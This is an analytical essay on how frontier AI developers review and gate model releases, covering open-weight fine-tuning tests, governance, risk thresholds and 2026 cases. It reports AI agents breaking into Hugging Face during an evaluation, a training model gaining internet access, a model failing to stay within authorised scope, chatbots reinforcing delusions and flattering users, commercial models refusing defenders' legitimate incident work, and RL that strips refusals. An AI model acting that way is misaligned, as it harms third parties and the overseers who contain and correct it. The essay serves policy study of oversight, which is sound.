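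Older, weaker evidence points the other way. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* reports that heavier users tended to be lonelier in studies lasting about a month. The MIT study had no control group, and OpenAI found that emotional conversations were common only among a small group of heavy users. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Such accounts explain how reliance might develop but can't show how common it is.

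*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that fell short of showing true psychological attachment or behavioural addiction. The evidence so far justifies long-term monitoring, but it does not prove that using chatbots leads to emotional reliance. An average effect near zero could still hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people. For example, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of users who were already delusional.

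Slow harms can also become harder to undo over time. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study which found that some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. If a developer discovers after a year that a model encourages dependence, suddenly withdrawing it will be hardest on the people who depend on it most. A gradual change with clear notice might do less damage, even though it keeps the flawed model in use for longer.

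### Reviewing a model after its release

Review before launch can't find every slow harm, so developers also need to reserve some expert time for models already in use. They have several tools for this later review, and most work much better when the model runs on their own servers.

| Tool | With a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | The developer can stop before the next, larger group | Fails, because anyone can copy the model and pass it on |
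| Long-run user studies | The results can lead to changes for every user | Still produce evidence, but can't change existing copies |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and block accounts | Fails for copies that run elsewhere |
| Incident reports | The developer can investigate and repair the model | Can still warn others, if someone can tell which model was involved |
| Re-review | A new finding can lead to tighter safeguards | Outsiders can test freely, but can't restrict the model |

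Staged access works only if the early group is large enough, resembles later users, and has access for at least as long as the harm takes to appear. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, while a group of 30,000 has a 95% chance. Use by approved companies can reveal a lot about how a model behaves in business software, but little about how it affects lonely people at home.

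In a long-run user study, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers a good design. It varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with the user, and assigned 2,028 UK adults to different strengths of this behaviour. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A review team could compare an old model with its successor in the same way, but at the current pace of launches, the developer might replace both before a year-long study ended. Studying features that carry over from one model to the next, such as long-term memory or a very affectionate manner, would be more useful.

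Monitoring finds problems sooner, but only if someone has decided what to look for. A classifier for malware requests will not detect that a user sees friends less often than last year. To find slow changes, a developer has to follow the same people over time, with their consent and good privacy protection. Incident reports can also miss slow changes, because they suit distinct events, such as a break-in or a suicide threat that the model mishandled. A person whose social life slowly shrinks may never have an incident to report.

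Re-review means retesting an existing model after elicitation methods or outside tools have improved. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends writing down in advance what would reopen a release decision. These conditions include comparable weights from a foreign developer, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections.

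Old safety research can also lose its value as models improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents this loss as a rate of decay. In one illustration, half of the knowledge survives each unit gain in capability. Nobody knows the real rate, but teams can still plan for the decay. A team that keeps its test software and old results might need only one expert-day per model to repeat the most important tests, or three expert-weeks for 15 supported models. It can then save longer investigations for models whose results have changed.

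### Testing a model before its weights become public

Because nobody can recall published weights, reviewers have to consider before launch what other people might turn the model into.

OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI's reviewers asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the High threshold in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

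To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers to harmful requests, reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

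The main comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. OpenAI had cut several biology-related training datasets roughly in half, but this did not noticeably weaken gpt-oss in biology.

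The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Every model scored zero in simulated networks unless it received hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might accept that many attempts when searching code in private, but they would be easy to notice on a live system.

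OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The team found that other open models already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss on most biology tests. The team had not given those models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

These were reasonable grounds for release but weaker evidence about the future. Many of the model's cyber failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Better software around the model might overcome some of these, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools were fairly simple. Their tests estimated the worst case using the methods of August 2025, but people will be able to apply later methods to the published weights. A safety margin below the threshold therefore matters more for open weights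 than for a hosted model.

Another problem with comparing each release to existing open models is that small gains can add up across developers, as they can within one company. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk. A developer can use other open models to judge how much difference its release makes, but it also needs a danger threshold that stays fixed as those models improve.

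Developers can also gain some evidence by hosting a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to Commey. OpenAI published the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it in 2019. In eleven days, a developer can discover a problem that appears abruptly, like GPT-4o's flattery, but can learn almost nothing about reliance that builds up over a year.

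In the example of waiting, a perfect one-month review improved the outcome by 14.5 units when the release was irreversible but worsened it by 7 when the developer could withdraw the model. An open-weight release should therefore get high priority for expert review before launch, while specialists can do more of their work on a similar hosted model after launch. This assumes that the hosted model can't cause irreversible harm before the developer notices, which is a poor assumption for serious biological or cyber risks.

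### The harm that withholding can cause

Waiting also causes harm that appears late or is permanent. A patient who misses a treatment because research took longer cannot get those months back, and a hospital cannot undo an attack it suffered because it lacked a good defensive tool. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where delaying action avoids spending that governments can't recover but may allow irreversible damage to the climate.

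The example can include these losses by raising the monthly benefit of release. In the irreversible case, a perfect one-month review is better than immediate release if the benefit is below about 19 units a month. Above that, the developer should release now despite the 5% chance of losing 600 units. With a less reliable review, a smaller benefit would justify immediate release.

Some economists also think that people overestimate what a pause would teach them. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, prefers small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which supports adjustable limits on the pace of development, describes the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had taught people a lot without causing significant harm. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before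 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens an argument based on the absence of harm so far, though it doesn't show that the 2023 pause would have been wise.

Hugging Face's response to the attack supports the case for better access to models. Commey writes that the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. They first tried leading commercial models through their developers' servers, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company. The incident shows that a safeguard can hinder a defender during an emergency, though one case can't show how often such refusals happen or how long the work would have taken without GLM 5.2.

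Commey's paper develops this into a mathematical model of who loses time when a developer withholds weights. It compares four policies:

- keeping the model on controlled servers
- giving selected defenders access first and publishing the weights later
- publishing the weights at once with default safeguards
- publishing them at once with minimal restrictions

The model distinguishes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. When access to an AI model is restricted, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a comparable one. They may develop one, buy access through an intermediary or use another company's release, and attackers may also steal one. If a group finds a substitute at rate λ, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − exp(−λt).

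In the baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 and defenders at a rate of 0.70, so after a year the attackers have a 61% chance of having one and the defenders 50%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release would therefore add more to the defenders' expected abilities at the one-year mark than to the sophisticated attackers'. But it would add most to opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove default safeguards, while opportunistic ones are often deterred by them.

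A head start helps defenders only if they finish deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. At the baseline rates, a head start of 1.72 years gives them about a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders deploy slowly and attackers find substitutes quickly, the chance with a one-year head start can be as low as 11%. The length of the head start therefore matters less than how quickly defenders can turn access into working protection.

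At the baseline, the head start comes out best, with a welfare score of −1.067, followed closely by safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Share with wider ranges of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
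| Head start for defenders | 31.3% | Not given separately here |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so these shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and the ranking depends heavily on the ranges he allows. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. Open release does better when many independent defenders can use the model to provide protection that a small group could not.

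Commey's model also includes irreversible loss as a fixed expected cost and assumes that the developer commits to a policy at the start. It leaves out the possibility that reviewers will learn something during a delay that changes the decision. It can therefore show who gains and loses access under each policy, but not how much another month of testing would be worth.

There is little evidence about how long attackers and defenders take to put a new model to use. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed systems released four to seven months earlier, a shorter lag than in 2025. This suggests that withholding a model's weights delays access to similar capabilities by less than it used to, but the lag between releases doesn't measure how long a particular criminal group or hospital needs to start using a model. A developer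 that withholds weights for security reasons should estimate those times, and one that publishes weights to help defenders should be able to say which defenders will deploy what, and when.

Defenders don't always need public weights. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without publishing it. Alternatively, a provider could prepare an emergency mode for identified responders, with isolated workspaces, records that nobody can secretly alter, and a later review of how they used it. Either arrangement would take some expert time to set up and test, but the developer could still change or end it if someone discovered a latent flaw.

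## The release decision

Between publishing a model and keeping it back, a developer has several other options, and each one needs different evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Release | Tests with strong elicitation put the model clearly below every danger threshold |
| Release with safeguards | The model would be dangerous without protection, but the protection holds up against the attackers the developer expects |
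| Restricted or staged access | The protection isn't good enough for everyone, but the developer can identify, monitor and cut off a smaller group |
| More testing | Results conflict or fall close to a threshold, and another test could change the decision |
| Delay | Reviewers have found a particular fault, and engineers expect to repair it |
| No release | Neither repairs nor limits on access would bring the remaining risk down far enough |

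Developers now usually release the strongest models with safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can make three kinds of argument about malicious users: that they can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Red-teaming provides evidence for the first argument but little evidence for the third, which depends on identity checks and on how well the company knows its customers.

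Restricted access relies mostly on that third argument, and companies have few written rules for deciding who gets it. Kembery and Reed call such decisions ad hoc and opaque in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024). They propose a grid with four groups of users, from governments to the general public, and four kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. For each combination, the company would assess risks and benefits and state in advance what would lead it to grant or withdraw access. They also warn that too much restriction can hold up safety research and leave a few people in control of a powerful technology. OpenAI's 2025 framework mentions identity checks and trusted customer relationships, but only as illustrations, so a reader can't tell who would qualify.

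It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance. A fixed level would be hard to set for threats as different as a virus and a cyber attack, but looser wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it.

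### Who decides and who can overrule the reviewers

At OpenAI, the reviewers on the Safety Advisory Group send their recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

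OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. However, the framework doesn't require a record of minority views, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. If five members favoured a launch and four opposed it, the chief executive could receive one recommendation and one set of reasons. The rules for moving a model from one stage to the next are looser. OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, in its November 2026 account of those rules.

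Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision together. They receive each draft Risk Report with internal criticism and any outside comments, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterward, they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Objections therefore reach people who can question the decision, though usually after it has been made. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

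The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument is the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic must also obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review of any report. It also approves the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can therefore arrive too late to affect the release decision, though Anthropic says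 it will try to complete these reviews earlier.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval is the main written check on a launch between Risk Reports. Staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. This channel is less useful to someone who thinks the company followed the policy but reached the wrong conclusion.

Once a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, the company's corporate governance bodies must agree that its safety case is adequate before general release. The company does not name one responsible person, so outsiders have a harder time telling who would overrule a worried reviewer.

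Outside testers have even less influence on the decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research.

### Two thresholds and the zone between them

A developer that can only release a model or withhold it needs one risk threshold. If it can also gather more evidence or release to fewer people, it needs two. It releases the model fully if the risk is below the lower threshold, withholds it if the risk is above the upper one, and gathers more evidence or limits the release if the risk is in between.

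The irreversible release from the earlier example of waiting shows how to derive the thresholds. The model would bring a benefit of 10 units a month for 12 months, and a latent flaw would cause a loss of 600. Let p be the chance of a flaw, given the reviewers' findings so far. Releasing the model has an expected value of 120 − 600p, and withholding it has a value of zero. A false clearance, meaning the release of a flawed model, loses a net 480 units, while a false alarm, meaning the withholding of a sound one, forgoes 120. If the developer can only release or withhold the model, it should release when p is below 120/(120 + 480), or 20%.

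Suppose one specialist could spend another four weeks on the model, with a 63% chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If the specialist finds a flaw, the developer withholds the model. Otherwise, the developer releases it a month late. This option is worth about 110 − 290p. It is better than releasing at once if p is above 3.2%, and better than withholding if p is below 38%.

| Assumptions | Release at once below | Withhold above | Single threshold without more testing |
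|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 600, benefit of 10 a month | 3.2% | 38% | 20% |
| Loss of 1,200, benefit of 10 a month | 1.5% | 22% | 10% |
| Loss of 600, benefit of 20 a month | 8.3% | 61% | 40% |

Both thresholds fall as the harm from a false clearance increases, and rise as the harm from a false alarm increases. The middle zone also depends on the quality of the test. If the extra month could not reveal anything, the zone would disappear and the developer would return to a single threshold of 20%.

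A narrower release is another option in the middle zone. Giving a tenth of users the model for a month, as in the earlier example, is worth 111 − 170p, which is better than a full release when p is above 2.1% and better than withholding when p is below 65%. These figures assume that a flaw would show up within the month and that a tenth of the users would suffer a tenth of the loss. Neither assumption is safe for a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe, and staged access is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

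The thresholds also depend on whose losses count. The developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through lost sales, but most of the loss from a false clearance falls on other people. If a developer counted only a tenth of the 600 units, it would release this model however likely the flaw was. This is a good reason to have someone other than the product's managers set the thresholds, and to set them before the results arrive.

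Reviewers never measure p directly, so they work from test results and their margins of error. Suppose a safeguard is allowed to fail in at most 2% of attempts, and testers see 3 failures in 300. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the result is in the middle zone. If testers saw 30 failures in 3,000 attempts, the interval would be about 0.7% to 1.4%, and the safeguard would pass.

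*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes a gate of this kind for AI tools inside companies, with three outcomes: reject, conditional and scale. The company sets thresholds before it sees the results, and for uses with higher stakes it compares the cautious end of the confidence interval with the threshold. If expert graders don't agree well enough with one another, the company has to revise the grading rules before using their scores. In a pilot at a bank, the best model for drafting credit memos had a hallucination rate of 1.6%, against a limit of 5%. That limit applies to memos, which a bank can correct, so the procedure is more useful to frontier developers than the numbers.

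On safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can similarly recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release. For dangerous abilities, OpenAI has in several cases acted at the lower threshold, through precautionary classification. It has not published even a rough probability for either threshold.

### Four decisions in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group, apparently mainly because of the model's cyber ability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in the February rewrite, so no cyber threshold in the policy could have required the restriction. Anthropic therefore most likely used its own judgement. In early April, it clarified that it might pause development or deployment even when its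 written commitments about competitors didn't call for it. Such discretion lets a company restrict a model that its rules would have allowed it to release, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra had two stages. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability, so it changed how it handled Astra internally. It paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, Help Net Security reported, and kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment.

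By the launch on 3 September, further tests had led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical. Although the evidence of danger had become stronger since August, OpenAI went ahead, probably because it had strengthened safeguards and narrowed access. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, while the public received a version that refused advanced cyber requests.

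It is harder to say whether the release met OpenAI's own standard. The framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 version describes safeguards only for the High standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet it does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI has described many of the controls it used for Astra, and they may well have been adequate, but outsiders can't check this without a published Critical standard.

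OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, the company cited it as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Reuters had relayed a more specific reason from a Wall Street Journal story, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, the decisive finding was about how the model tended to behave. Great ability alone would not have ruled out GPT-6.1, because OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber ability. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the story, so withholding GPT-6.1 only delayed an upgrade for customers.

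Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch in June 2026, probably because of something outside Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service mentions an Anthropic model suspended by government order, which may be Fable 5. It isn't clear which finding, if any, led to the order, so we can't count the suspension as a case of a safety test changing a release decision. If the government did order the suspension, people not named in Anthropic's policy had the final say. The suspension was possible only because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled.

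The two OpenAI cases give the clearest evidence of the four that findings can change a release decision. They also show why reviewers need to test behaviour and safeguards separately from ability. Measuring only cyber ability would have given reviewers a reason to restrict both Astra models, but they might have missed the reported reason for withholding GPT-6.1.

### When a gate at public release is too late

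In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber abilities. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the model as unreleased and separate from Astra. A review at public release could not have prevented the attack, because nobody had yet proposed releasing the model. The harm came from a test meant to measure danger. Before running such a test, reviewers have to ask what would happen if the model performed as well as they feared, and whether their containment would hold.

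OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed for some earlier checks. OpenAI could select a checkpoint for review during development if its forecasts suggested a severe risk before release. The framework also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability. But it left much of the timing to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI added its safety reviews between stages only after the incident.

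Reviewers have different evidence at each gate:

| Gate | What reviewers can examine | What they mostly have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Results from earlier models, forecasts, and tests of the containment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Before internal use | A trained checkpoint's behaviour, and how well monitors can follow it | Alignment, limits on what the model can reach, and monitoring |
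| Before public release | The model's abilities, and its safeguards against hostile users | Refusals, classifiers and limits on access |

Before training, nobody can test how the finished model will behave, so OpenAI relies more on containment at that stage. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

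Containment can fail after a run has passed its gate. On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration flaw. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Monitoring has to cover the time between gates. Help Net Security reported that, in August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff were expected to pause the work if the alert suggested a serious breach and they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Even if every target is met, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is far shorter than the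 three days of the Hugging Face attack, but people and automated investigators would spend most of the hour deciding whether the alert is real.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training runs, which would make the earliest gate more formal. In November, it said it had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. A written case is most useful if somebody can reject it, but in its account OpenAI doesn't say that the Safety Advisory Group must approve each one.

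### What earlier gates would cost

Researchers lose time whenever their work has to wait for a required check. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the August requirements that however long it took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". Help Net Security reported significant costs and delays to frontier research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, so that the new rules would delay it less.

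Earlier gates also take expert time, partly because more models reach them. Suppose a developer has 20 large training runs a year, uses 14 of the resulting models internally and releases 10. Suppose also that each training gate takes 2 expert-weeks, each internal gate takes 4 and each release review takes 12. The release reviews alone would take 120 expert-weeks, and all three gates would take 216. If the earlier work shortened each release review to 8 expert-weeks, the total would be 176, still almost 50% more than the original release reviews alone.

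A team with no extra experts could instead do some of its review earlier. Suppose a fifth of the harm from a latent flaw would occur during internal use and the rest after release. Twelve weeks of review just before release would find the flaw with 95% probability but could prevent only the harm after release, or about 76% of the total on average. If the experts did four of those weeks before internal use and the other eight just before release, they would prevent about 89%.

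Some of the early work would become outdated as the model changed. If this made the first four weeks only half as productive, the experts would still prevent about 81% of the harm. Moving the work earlier would then be worthwhile if more than about 8% of the harm would occur before release. That share may well be smaller for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it could be much larger for a model that can break into computer networks and runs for days on the company's own systems.

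The calculation assumes that the developer eventually releases the model. Experts at an early gate will sometimes review models that the developer later abandons, and that time won't reduce harm after release. A developer could use automated tests and a standard containment check for low-risk runs, and reserve experts for runs that might produce a clear jump in cyber ability or autonomy.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

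Even a well-placed gate is less useful if the developer can lower its standard because a rival has released something similar. Companies have included clauses allowing this since the first safety frameworks. The evaluator METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Holden Karnofsky in 2023, suggested that a company might continue its work in some scenarios where rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and the company had exhausted other ways to prevent them. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

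Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Despite these exceptions, many readers took Anthropic's promise to pause as unconditional. In February 2026, the company dropped that promise and separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

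Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks that if careful companies slow down while others don't, the careless ones may take the lead. He also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone, because a company may go a long time without being able to show that a risk is either low or high. A company that paused during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm. For example, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

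He also argues that if a finding of danger would force a company to stop for years, its staff are under pressure not to reach that finding. Removing the automatic pause could make their risk assessments more honest.

However, Karnofsky credits the old policy with results Anthropic probably would not have achieved otherwise. Staff in many departments had to cooperate to make the models resistant to jailbreaks, and the written requirement gave them a reason to prioritize it. This suggests that difficult commitments work when the company can meet them with effort. In his view, the much harder security requirements for future models did not have the same effect because nobody saw a realistic way to meet them in time.

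Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an openly conditional commitment to one that the company would break. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer might also have alerted governments in a way that a critical report can't. They suggest less demanding commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

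The disagreement is partly about how much one company's safeguards achieve. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, and an equally capable rival model is available without them. If four out of five attackers would switch to the rival model when blocked, the first company's safeguards prevent only 20 units. If both models had safeguards and attackers had no other model to use, the safeguards could prevent all 100 units. Each company can therefore correctly say that its own safeguards achieve little alone, even though safeguards on both models would prevent much more harm.

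OpenAI still has a clause that would let it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it ties the minimum level of protection to whichever capable developer is least careful.

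Under its current policy, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past its threshold for automated AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its protection matches or exceeds theirs. These commitments don't apply to a model that is dangerous only in biology or cybersecurity, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

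All of these clauses require a company to know what its rivals have built and how well they protect it. Its experts can test a competitor's public model, but they can't see how quickly the competitor notices misuse or what it runs internally. If a thorough comparison took six expert-weeks, it would take half as much expert time as a twelve-expert-week review of one of the company's own models. A company that skips the comparison has little basis for claiming that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards.

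## Deadlines and unfinished reviews

A model may be ready for release before its reviewers have finished reviewing it. When releases keep arriving faster than a team can review them, the team has to let a queue build up, shorten its reviews, or let some releases through unreviewed. A deadline limits the queue, but somebody still has to decide what happens to a release whose review is unfinished at the deadline.

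### How quickly a queue grows

In M/M/1, the simplest model in queueing theory, one team reviews releases in the order they arrive. Releases arrive at random, and reviews vary randomly in length around an average. If the team is busy for a share ρ of the time, a release waits an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) review lengths before its review starts. If reviews average three weeks, the average wait is 12 weeks for a team busy 80% of the time and 57 weeks for one busy 95% of the time.

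The two workloads are similar, with a release arriving every 3.75 weeks on average in the first case and every 3.2 weeks in the second. But a team can't save unused time from a quiet month for a busy one, and at 95% it has very little spare time to clear a backlog. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing. If one team had to review a new release every two weeks, roughly the combined pace of OpenAI and Anthropic, 13 releases would arrive in half a year and the team would finish about nine.

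The average wait also depends on how releases arrive and how the teams are organised:

| Arrangement | Wait at 80% busy | Wait at 95% busy |
|---|---|---|
| One team, random arrivals | 12 weeks | 57 weeks |
| The same, but every review takes exactly three weeks | 6 weeks | 28.5 weeks |
| One team, releases arriving two at a time | 19.5 weeks | 87 weeks |
| Two teams sharing one queue, with twice as many releases | 5.3 weeks | 27.8 weeks |

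Clustered launches make the wait longer because a team that was idle last week now has two models to review. Two teams that share a queue shorten the wait because neither is idle while a release is waiting for the other. This works only if both teams can review any release. If one team is made up of biologists and the other of cyber specialists, each has its own queue and the wait goes back to 12 weeks.

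These are long-run averages, and a team that started with an empty queue would take years to approach them. No developer would wait 57 weeks, since its model would be out of date by then, so the team would probably shorten its reviews. Shortening them from three weeks to two would reduce the 57-week wait to about three and a half weeks. But under the detection formula used earlier, a team of four specialists would then miss about 13.5% of latent flaws instead of 5%. Outsiders may not notice that reviews have become shallower, although they can easily see a long queue.

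### What happens when time runs out

A review rule needs a default outcome for releases whose review is unfinished. There are three main possibilities, and each gives developers and reviewers different incentives:

| Default | How a developer can benefit | What reviewers may be tempted to do |
|---|---|---|
| Release waits for clearance | Submit early and answer questions quickly, or keep the model just below the threshold for review | Ask for one more test, since they are blamed for missed dangers more than for delays |
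| Release proceeds when time expires | Submit late or incomplete material and answer slowly | Rush, or raise broad objections just before the deadline |
| Release proceeds under restrictions | Help finish the review, because a full release is worth more | Leave the restrictions in place and move on to the next model |

Lawmakers have proposed versions of the first two. S. 2938, a Senate bill, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with the bill's requirements, which include providing detailed information about training and architecture. The copy on congress.wiki sets fines of at least $1 million per day.

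Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, is much closer to the second default. A developer would have to give the NSA a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill does not require the agency's approval, so a developer that met the deadline could apparently release the model on day 22 even if the tests were unfinished. A developer that did not provide access would have seven days after a notice of violation to withdraw the model and hand it over. Otherwise, it would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's security guidance. The fine for a late submission could therefore depend partly on how quickly the agency worked. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors for the bill.

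CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* describes a softer penalty. The advocacy group ARI proposes withholding government contracts from companies whose models fail a security review. This would matter most to companies that sell to the government. It would also need a rule for companies whose reviews are unfinished, since they have neither passed nor failed.

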